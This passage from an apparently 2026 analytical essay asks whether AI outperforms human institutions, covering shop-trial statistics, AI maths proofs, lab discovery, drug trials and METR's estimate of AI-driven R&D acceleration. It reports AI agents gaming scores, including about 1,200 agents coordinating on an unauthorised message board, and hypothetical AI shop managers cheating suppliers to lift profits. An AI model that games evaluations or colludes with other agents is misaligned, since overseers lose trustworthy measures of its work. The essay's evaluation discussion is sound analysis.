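Let the standard deviation of profits be 30% of the average, and let the AI's true advantage be 10%. The testers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the 5% level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting the 10% advantage if it exists (80% power). The standard formula for the number of shops in each group is:

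n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/10)² ≈ 142

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last part is the standard deviation divided by the difference, so halving the difference means roughly four times as many shops:

| AI's true advantage | Shops in each group | Total starting capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 566 | $226 million |
| 10% | 142 | $57 million |
| 20% | 36 | $14 million |
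| 30% | 16 | $6 million |

With ten shops in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an advantage of about 38% or more. Adjusting for each shop's profit in the previous year would reduce the number of shops needed to detect a smaller advantage. If profits in the two years had a correlation of 0.8, 51 shops in each group would be enough to detect a 10% advantage.

The formula assumes that the shops' results are independent, which they might not be if one AI ran them all. If the AI misjudged the weather before a hot bank holiday, 142 shops might run out of ice cream at once. Adding more shops wouldn't help much with this problem, but repeating the trial in another year would.

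Tests in simulated shops would be far cheaper to repeat, and several business benchmarks already use such simulations. But the simulated customers and suppliers are often language models too, and Barres and colleagues consider it an open question whether these are good substitutes for people.

### Cheating, help and money

An AI might raise its score without running the shop well. It could stop servicing the fridges, pay suppliers late or sell food past its date. METR looks for this behaviour in its own tests, using software and human reviewers to check suspicious runs before it publishes a result. The problem can get much worse than a few bad runs. According to Barres and colleagues, about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attempt to game their scores.

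People game targets too. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because managers had set them sales quotas. The shop trial would therefore need outside auditors for both groups, who should keep inspecting the shops for several months after the year ends in case the damage appears late. They should also report law-breaking separately from profit. An AI that makes an extra 10% by cheating its suppliers may be competent, but readers couldn't detect the cheating from the profit figure alone.

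Leaked answers are less of a problem here than in the 1911 test, because nobody can have read about next year's sales. They would matter again if the testers replayed old sales records to save money, since a model's training data might include the fact that a pandemic closed the offices nearby in March 2020. *InquiTree* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, checks for this problem by comparing results on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff, and found that the agents did worse on the newer papers.

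Human help is harder to exclude. If the AI orders 400 litres of milk instead of 40, a shop assistant will probably correct the order without telling anyone, and the AI will get credit for her judgment. Forbidding such corrections would be unrealistic, since human managers depend on their staff in the same way. Instead, the testers could log every correction and compare how many each group needed. They should also log any calls from the AI company's engineers and count the cost of their time as a shop expense.

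The result can also depend on how much is spent. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and people would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than people only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from two of the models were random noise.

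An AI might therefore beat human managers when each shop has $200,000 to spend and lose to them when each has $2 million. The trial would have to use more than one budget to detect this, which would multiply its cost again.

A win over 142 corner shops also wouldn't show that an AI could outperform a large retailer, which designs its own supply chain and negotiates with governments. There aren't 142 comparable large retailers to assign at random, and there is only one World Health Organization. Testers could instead randomise parts of the work. For example, an AI could plan the malaria campaigns in half of a country's districts while the health ministry plans the rest. That would test planning in the districts, but not the work of raising the money and persuading the government to let the campaign in.

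## Does AI make scientific discoveries that research communities could not?

Open problems in mathematics let us compare AI with a research community, even though nobody can randomly assign half of a science to AI. If a problem has stayed open for fifty years, everyone who tried to solve it in that time has failed. An AI that solves it has done something the whole field hadn't managed, and other people can check the answer.

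AI has recently made many discoveries that research communities could not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a single year. The recent rate is therefore at least 70 times the earlier average. AI found some of the recent solutions alone, and people who relied heavily on it found others.

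djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share matters because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so a fast machine could make a lot of progress just by checking many cases.

The ranking measures how much attention a problem gets, which may differ from how hard people have tried to solve it. Hundreds of papers may mention a problem only because they assume an answer to it. Less famous problems may be open because hardly anyone has worked on them. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems for testing AI, the mathematicians who supplied the problems estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one. Their estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100. Solving a famous problem is much better evidence that AI can outperform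 a research community than solving one that only three people have seriously attempted.

### Ten thousand agents, or three hours

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with 10,000 agents that worked together for 88 hours, according to topontiki.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026). The agents then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. If we count an agent's hour as equal to a person's, the search took about 440 years of full-time work. An institute with 44 mathematicians would need ten years to work the hours that the agents worked in under four days.

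The company produced its next results without such a team. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, most of the papers came from a single standard prompt that told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers.

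*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result used roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, or about three hours on an ordinary paid plan. That is far too little to run thousands of agents. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

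The model made no progress on nine in ten of the problems. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, so outsiders can't tell whether the model struggles with the same problems as people.

These results fit Grace's exception for mathematics, where the first AI to outperform the best human outperforms everyone. AI can outperform an institution most easily in mathematics, because institutions there add the least to what their best members can do alone. The October results show that AI can beat the best individuals at proving theorems. They are weaker evidence that AI could replace an organisation whose members depend on one another's work, though the 10,000 cooperating agents suggest that AI can do some of this interdependent work too.

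The comparison is also between mathematicians and an AI trained on their published work. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose first impressions appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

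Suppose you are planning a dinner, and your friends send you conditions. Each condition has three parts, such as "Anna comes, Ben stays away, or Chloe comes," and at least one part has to hold. Computer scientists use the name 3-SAT for the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies every condition.

You can check a given list in minutes, but finding one may be very hard. With n possible guests there are 2^n lists, so each extra guest doubles the work of trying them all. A hundred guests give about 10^30 lists. Before October 2026, the best algorithms people had found took about 31% longer for each extra guest, or roughly 400 billion steps for a hundred guests.

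Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago that nobody could remove this kind of growth. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) defines their Exponential Time Hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time is exponential. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm's worst-case time grows by at least some fixed percentage, perhaps a small one, for every extra guest. Hundreds of studies in computer science and biology relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

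OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in late October that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. If that power were n divided by its base-2 logarithm (the real formula is different), it would be about 100, or a tenth of n, for a thousand guests, and about 50,000, or a twentieth of n, for a million. As the number of guests grows, the percentage that each extra guest adds to the running time shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis ruled out.

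People supplied the question, and Anthropic says an internal Claude model then found the core algorithm on 16 October without further human input. The result has no immediate use, because even 2^100 steps would take the fastest computers thousands of years.

This comparison is a little unfair to the research community, because most researchers built on the hypothesis and had little reason to try to disprove it. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher at MIT, had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated. Still, a shared assumption that discourages researchers from looking is a weakness of the institution, and an AI that finds what they missed has exploited that weakness.

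### Proving that no shortcut exists

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each published on 23 November, makes a cleaner comparison because complexity theorists had wanted to prove this conjecture since Leslie Valiant made it in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar-looking calculations, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

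Larger grids have many more terms. A 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. But there is a shortcut for the determinant, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it. Take the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Subtracting three times the top row from the bottom row leaves (1, 2) and (0, −2):

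| | Determinant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| After the subtraction | −2 − 0 = −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

The zeros eliminate most of the terms. A computer can find the determinant of the 13-by-13 grid in about 1,500 steps by producing more zeros. This method doesn't work for the permanent because it changes the permanent's value, here from 10 to −2. The permanent is useful, though. If 13 people apply for 13 jobs, and we write 1 where a person is qualified for a job and 0 where they aren't, the permanent is the number of ways to fill all the jobs with qualified people.

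The best general method for the permanent takes a little over twice as many steps each time the grid grows by one row and column. Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps, meaning at most some fixed power of the grid's size, such as its cube. VP is roughly the class of calculations that can be done in polynomially many steps, and VNP includes everything in VP as well as the permanent. The proof shows that the two classes differ.

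A proof that no shortcut exists has to cover methods nobody has thought of, so failing to find one is not enough. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. A researcher found the route in March 2003, but proving that no shorter one existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of 85 years on one computer. Valiant's conjecture covers infinitely many grids, so searching could not have settled it. Anthropic's 70-page argument has passed three independently written proof checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. The related and more famous P versus NP problem remains open.

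Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In the account that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge suggested combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for more than 150 years, so this was clearly something the field had not done, but a mathematician and an AI did it together.

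Cryptography offers a similar test, since people trust a cipher largely because many experts have failed to break it. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old standard for encryption and digital signatures. Anthropic had used Claude to find other cryptographic weaknesses in the summer. It spent $100,000 on computing and, Willison (2026) reports, told the model that it was "not looking for low hanging fruit".

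### Answers and understanding

Whether AI has outperformed the field of mathematics depends on the field's goal, and many mathematicians deny that this is to settle as many problems as possible. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published an open letter warning that AI companies could shut down lines of research without adding new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by early October.

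The Riemann proof has been hard for mathematicians to understand. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said that the object of mathematics is to ask why, and that the proof doesn't answer this at all. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon compressed the code to 300,000 lines, and that some of the best mathematicians are beginning to understand it.

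Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, worries that good problems will run out. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem whose answer would teach us nothing, such as finding a very distant digit of pi. *Slopocalypse*, a hostile response to the October release, argues that mathematicians reward solved problems as a proxy for new understanding, and accuses OpenAI of exploiting this weakness.

There is some evidence against this complaint. The October papers include a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, and four other papers in the release build on it. Root.cz notes that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions), so the AI seems to be developing general tools as well as answers. If models get better at explaining their proofs, part of the complaint will disappear. Impagliazzo told AFP that AI would now do most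 of the solving, and that people would verify and explain the results "until next year".

Whether people can understand an AI's proofs or find them elegant matters less to the argument about catastrophic risk than it does to mathematicians. A government with a new way to break codes could read its rivals' messages even if nobody understood why the method worked. An AI that could use its own theorems wouldn't need to make them elegant. Judged only on competence, AI has overtaken the mathematical community at proving theorems, but we know less about how it compares at inventing new subjects.

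The results have also moved some power from the field to two companies. Paturi pointed out that publishing a proof doesn't give other researchers access to the system that found it, and that whoever controls such systems can shape what gets studied. None of this gives the models goals of their own. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes because OpenAI told them to, and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company gave that instruction after hearing that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

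### Cheap answers and expensive ones

The proof of the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but the statement it proves takes only nine lines in Lean. A mathematician can read those nine lines and let the Lean checker verify the proof. A model can also make thousands of attempts and discard the failures before anyone sees them. After the full proof appeared, Yudkowsky said that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself.

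If he is right, we should already see faster progress wherever answers are easy to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public data from August, found mixed evidence of this. Programmers fixed 9 security holes in the widely used program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, many of them with AI's help. Progress in mathematics had sped up somewhat. But progress had not clearly sped up on any of the survey's seven measures of how efficient algorithms are, which included the strength of the chess program Stockfish, even though a computer can check improvements on most of them.

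One of the seven has changed since the August survey. Multiplying two n by n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 steps, and theorists have been trying to lower the exponent since 1969. Six improvements from 2010 to 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. In November, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as those six combined. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

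Most science has no such checker. According to the survey, physicists, chemists and biologists rely on their peers' judgment because no single number measures the quality of their work. Even a beautiful theory in physics needs an experiment to confirm it. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens to look for a realistic quantum theory of gravity and didn't find one. Physicists haven't found one in decades of looking either, so this failure doesn't show whether AI is better or worse than the research community.

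### What AI has found in the laboratory

The best-known attempt to use AI for laboratory science is Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). It is a small organisation of AI agents. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and some agents read the literature and propose hypotheses while others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs to give them chess-style ratings, and further agents combine and improve the highest-rated ones.

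FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a similar system that also analyses the results of experiments and suggests the next ones (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, robots tried them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Together they tested more than 36,000 recipes.

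| System and topic | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiments | What the experiments showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist, leukaemia | Google's researchers and medical experts | Laboratory scientists | Several existing drugs that it proposed slowed the growth of leukaemia cells |
| AI co-scientist, liver scarring | A group at Stanford | The same group | Drugs aimed at two of its three suggested targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
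| AI co-scientist, bacterial genes | A group at Imperial College London | The same group, before the AI saw the question | Its top-ranked explanation matched the group's unpublished result |
| Robin, a common cause of blindness | FutureHouse's researchers | FutureHouse's researchers | A glaucoma drug helped cells from the retina to clear away debris |
| GPT-5, protein production | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Ginkgo's robots | The protein cost 40% less to make than with the previous best recipe |

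People chose the question in every case and did the experiments in all but the last. None of the treatments had been through a trial in patients when the results came out. The discoveries were real but modest, and a good research group could have made any of them.

The bacterial result attracted the most attention. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and the AI co-scientist suggested the same answer in two days: the pieces of DNA take tails from different viruses and use them to enter different bacteria. But most of the ten years went on experiments that the AI didn't have to do, and the group supplied the proof that the answer was right. The AI could also read a 2023 paper in which the group had shown that this DNA uses viral tails, so the remaining step was smaller than the comparison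 between ten years and two days suggests.

The Stanford experiment compared the AI with a human expert more directly. Its leader, Gary Peltz, tested two drugs he had chosen himself alongside three based on the AI's suggestions. Two of the AI's three drugs worked, and neither of Peltz's did. With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If two successes were distributed at random among the five, both would fall among the AI's three 30% of the time. Even a much larger trial of this kind would compare the AI with one expert rather than with everyone who studies the liver.

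Systems like these seem to be better at analyzing data than at interpreting the results. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers in a typical run. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements that came directly from data analysis and 58% for those that interpreted the findings.

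All of these systems used models from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than the ones that proved theorems in the autumn of 2026. Newer models would probably suggest better hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses would still mean waiting for cells to grow. If people spend one year of a five-year project thinking and four years on experiments, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to four years.

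AI could save more time by choosing better experiments. If one hypothesis in twenty is right and each takes three months to test, a laboratory that tests them one at a time will need an average of five years to find a right one. If one in five of the AI's hypotheses were right, the average would fall to fifteen months. How far the advances in mathematics carry over to the laboratory may therefore depend on whether AI can identify the hypotheses worth testing.

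### Choosing what to study

OpenAI hardly had to choose among its 4,000 problems because it had the resources to try them all. A laboratory that can run only six experiments a year has to choose them well, as does a funding agency that can fund only ten of a hundred applications.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human judges was 77%, so the best model's score was a bit more than a third of the way from chance to human performance.

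Even that may overstate the models' judgment of research, because with 92 pairs the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and a model that was only guessing could have scored 60% by luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. Given the same margin of error, a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad research. But the new results provide no evidence that models' judgment had improved while AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

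The labels are experts' opinions, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them, which is the weakness Manheim described. This probably doesn't explain scores near chance, because even an outstanding judge should agree with the experts about the obvious cases. The human score of 77% is also for individual judges. Funding agencies use panels, whose members can argue and correct each other, and a panel might well score higher.

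AI did much better when it had a numerical score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

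This is closer to a comparison with an institution than Peltz's two drugs are, since 28 people is the size of a substantial laboratory. But beating a collection of ideas from 28 people is different from beating a laboratory where they work together for a year, build on each other's failed attempts and argue about what to try next. The agents also started with failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. A good safety team has to notice new failures, and may decide halfway through a project that it has been measuring the wrong thing.

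## Can AI invent technology and get it working?

A research group has mostly finished its job once it has found something out and published it. A company that wants to sell a new battery still has most of its work ahead. Invention has roughly five stages, and an AI could be better than any company at one of them and no help with the next:

| Stage | What happens | For a battery |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone sees a need and a possible way to meet it | Replace the lithium with sodium, which is cheaper |
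| Design | Someone works out the details | Choose the material and thickness of each layer |
| Prototype | Someone builds one to see if it works | Make a cell that survives 1,000 charges |
| Production | A factory makes many, cheaply and reliably | Make a million cells a day, almost none of which catch fire |
| Adoption | People buy it and the law allows it | Carmakers sign contracts and regulators approve the cars |

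Organisations matter most at the later stages of developing a technology, because a chemist can have an idea alone but running a battery factory takes many people. AI already supplies useful ideas, such as the liver drugs that Gary Peltz tested at Stanford, and has produced designs that companies use.

### How AlphaEvolve designs things

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* how it works:

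1. A person supplies a program to start from, and a scorer, which is a second program that gives any version of the first one a number, such as its running time.
2. AlphaEvolve shows some of the best versions so far to a language model.
3. The model proposes changes.
4. The scorer tests each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps the promising ones and drops the rest.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times.

The model can be wrong most of the time, because the scorer throws out its bad ideas at little cost.

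AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 grid is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 grids, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. The reduction from 49 to 48 grows when a program nests the new method inside itself. A 1,024-by-1,024 grid has five levels of 4-by-4 grids, so the new method needs (48/49)^5 as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 10% fewer. That doesn't guarantee a faster program, since computers also spend time on additions and on moving data.

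The practical gains came from less famous problems. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies grids of numbers, and Google's engineers checked the change and added it to the design of an upcoming AI chip. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. For Google's Gemini models, it wrote faster code that cut training time by 1%. These percentages are small, but Google spends a great deal on computing, and its engineers had already worked hard on all three problems.

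The scheduling rule went from idea to adoption quickly because Google already owned the computers and didn't need anyone else's permission. AlphaEvolve also had a scorer that measured what Google wanted, but often a score is only a rough measure of what people want. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

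### Drugs and materials

Drugs need much slower tests. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment in a large number of patients. Drugs that companies found with the help of AI or similar software have had mixed results:

| Drug and company | Disease | Phase and date of result | Result |
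|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Phase 3, December 2025 | It cleared skin better than a placebo did |
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 2, June 2025 | At the highest dose, patients could breathe out 98 ml more air than before. On the placebo they lost 20 ml |
| REC-994, Recursion | Cerebral cavernous malformation, a defect of blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2, May 2025 | Recursion dropped it after early signs of benefit faded |
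| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2, April 2023 | It worked no better than a placebo |

AI's role differed from drug to drug. Zasocitinib came largely from software that simulates the physics of molecules. Recursion's REC-994 was an existing compound that the company's software matched to a new disease. Rentosertib is the clearest case of AI design, because Insilico used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule that acts on it. The drug's trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so the benefit could still disappear in a larger one. Insilico took about 18 months to pick the molecule and more than four years after that to publish the phase 2 result.

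*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) covers trials up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, which is well above the industry's usual rate. Of the 10 that had finished phase 2, 4 succeeded, about the industry average, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. This pattern would make sense if AI were good at designing safe molecules but no better than drug companies at knowing which protein causes a disease. Later models may do better, but it will take years of trials to find out.

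New materials have a similar gap between design and use. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. In the same year, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, initially reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. It argued that in many cases the A-Lab had probably made a known material whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the prediction assumed.

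Before a stable crystal can become a product, somebody also has to find out whether it conducts electricity, survives damp and costs less than the material it would replace. GNoME listed many more candidates than any materials institute had, but the institutes still do most of the work that follows.

### Robots and driverless cars

Getting technology working also takes physical work, and AI is starting to do some of it. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. A working production line is a much harder test than a laboratory bench, but 96% is low for a factory. If that rate applies to each part, only about two-thirds of ten-part boxes would be packed correctly the first time (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). Google DeepMind called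 the trial a proof of concept, which puts it at the prototype stage.

The public now uses driverless cars. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2020 Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

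In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

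The crash figures and the suspension are compatible, because a car can be much safer than people on ordinary days and still mishandle a situation that almost any person would understand, such as a line of police cars across the road. The suspension reduced Waymo's power without changing its competence.

### AI that helps to build better AI

AI development is the best-measured case. An AI company can come up with an idea, test it on a small model and use it in a large one, all on its own computers, and it records most of what happens.

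For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They looked at internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

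The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about two years' worth of its earlier progress each year.

That number depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index also lacks equal-sized units, which was Lewis's objection to capability measures in general, so "twice as fast" partly reflects how the index is scaled. Finally, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI improves more slowly at messier work.

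METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own. In informal polls on the office messaging system, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster employees don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

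Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

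He has a point, but Anthropic's own summaries have not always matched what it knew. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, that it called a figure above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

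### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The 80% is a judgment, because nobody can run Anthropic for a year without AI to see how fast it would have gone. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have got a one-off gain from training models to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index had also roughly doubled in speed a year earlier, in 2024, when it began this training on a large scale. Few people credited AI agents for that speedup, because the agents weren't yet good enough to help much.

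Epoch AI has found some support for the first half of this account. Three of its four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth didn't. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that weren't the focus of the new training.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since. If better reasoning training caused the jump, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should continue at about its new speed, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should speed up again.

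### What OpenAI's loss shows

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, the loss of language models. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss on part of the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

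Writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and error, which the loss doesn't measure. So part of the sevenfold increase comes from how slowly the loss fell in the earlier period. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that general capability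 indices show no matching break. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when writing an answer.

OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens around the time of GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, the earlier decline would look slower than it was. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone did, because OpenAI published the scores but not the code it tested on. Microsoft, which has access to the test, reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model.

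The 2026 drop in loss is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) goes further and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human ideas at once. OpenAI's account is compatible with most of gw's argument.

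Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, has since published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a basis for limiting development, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

### Who leads the research

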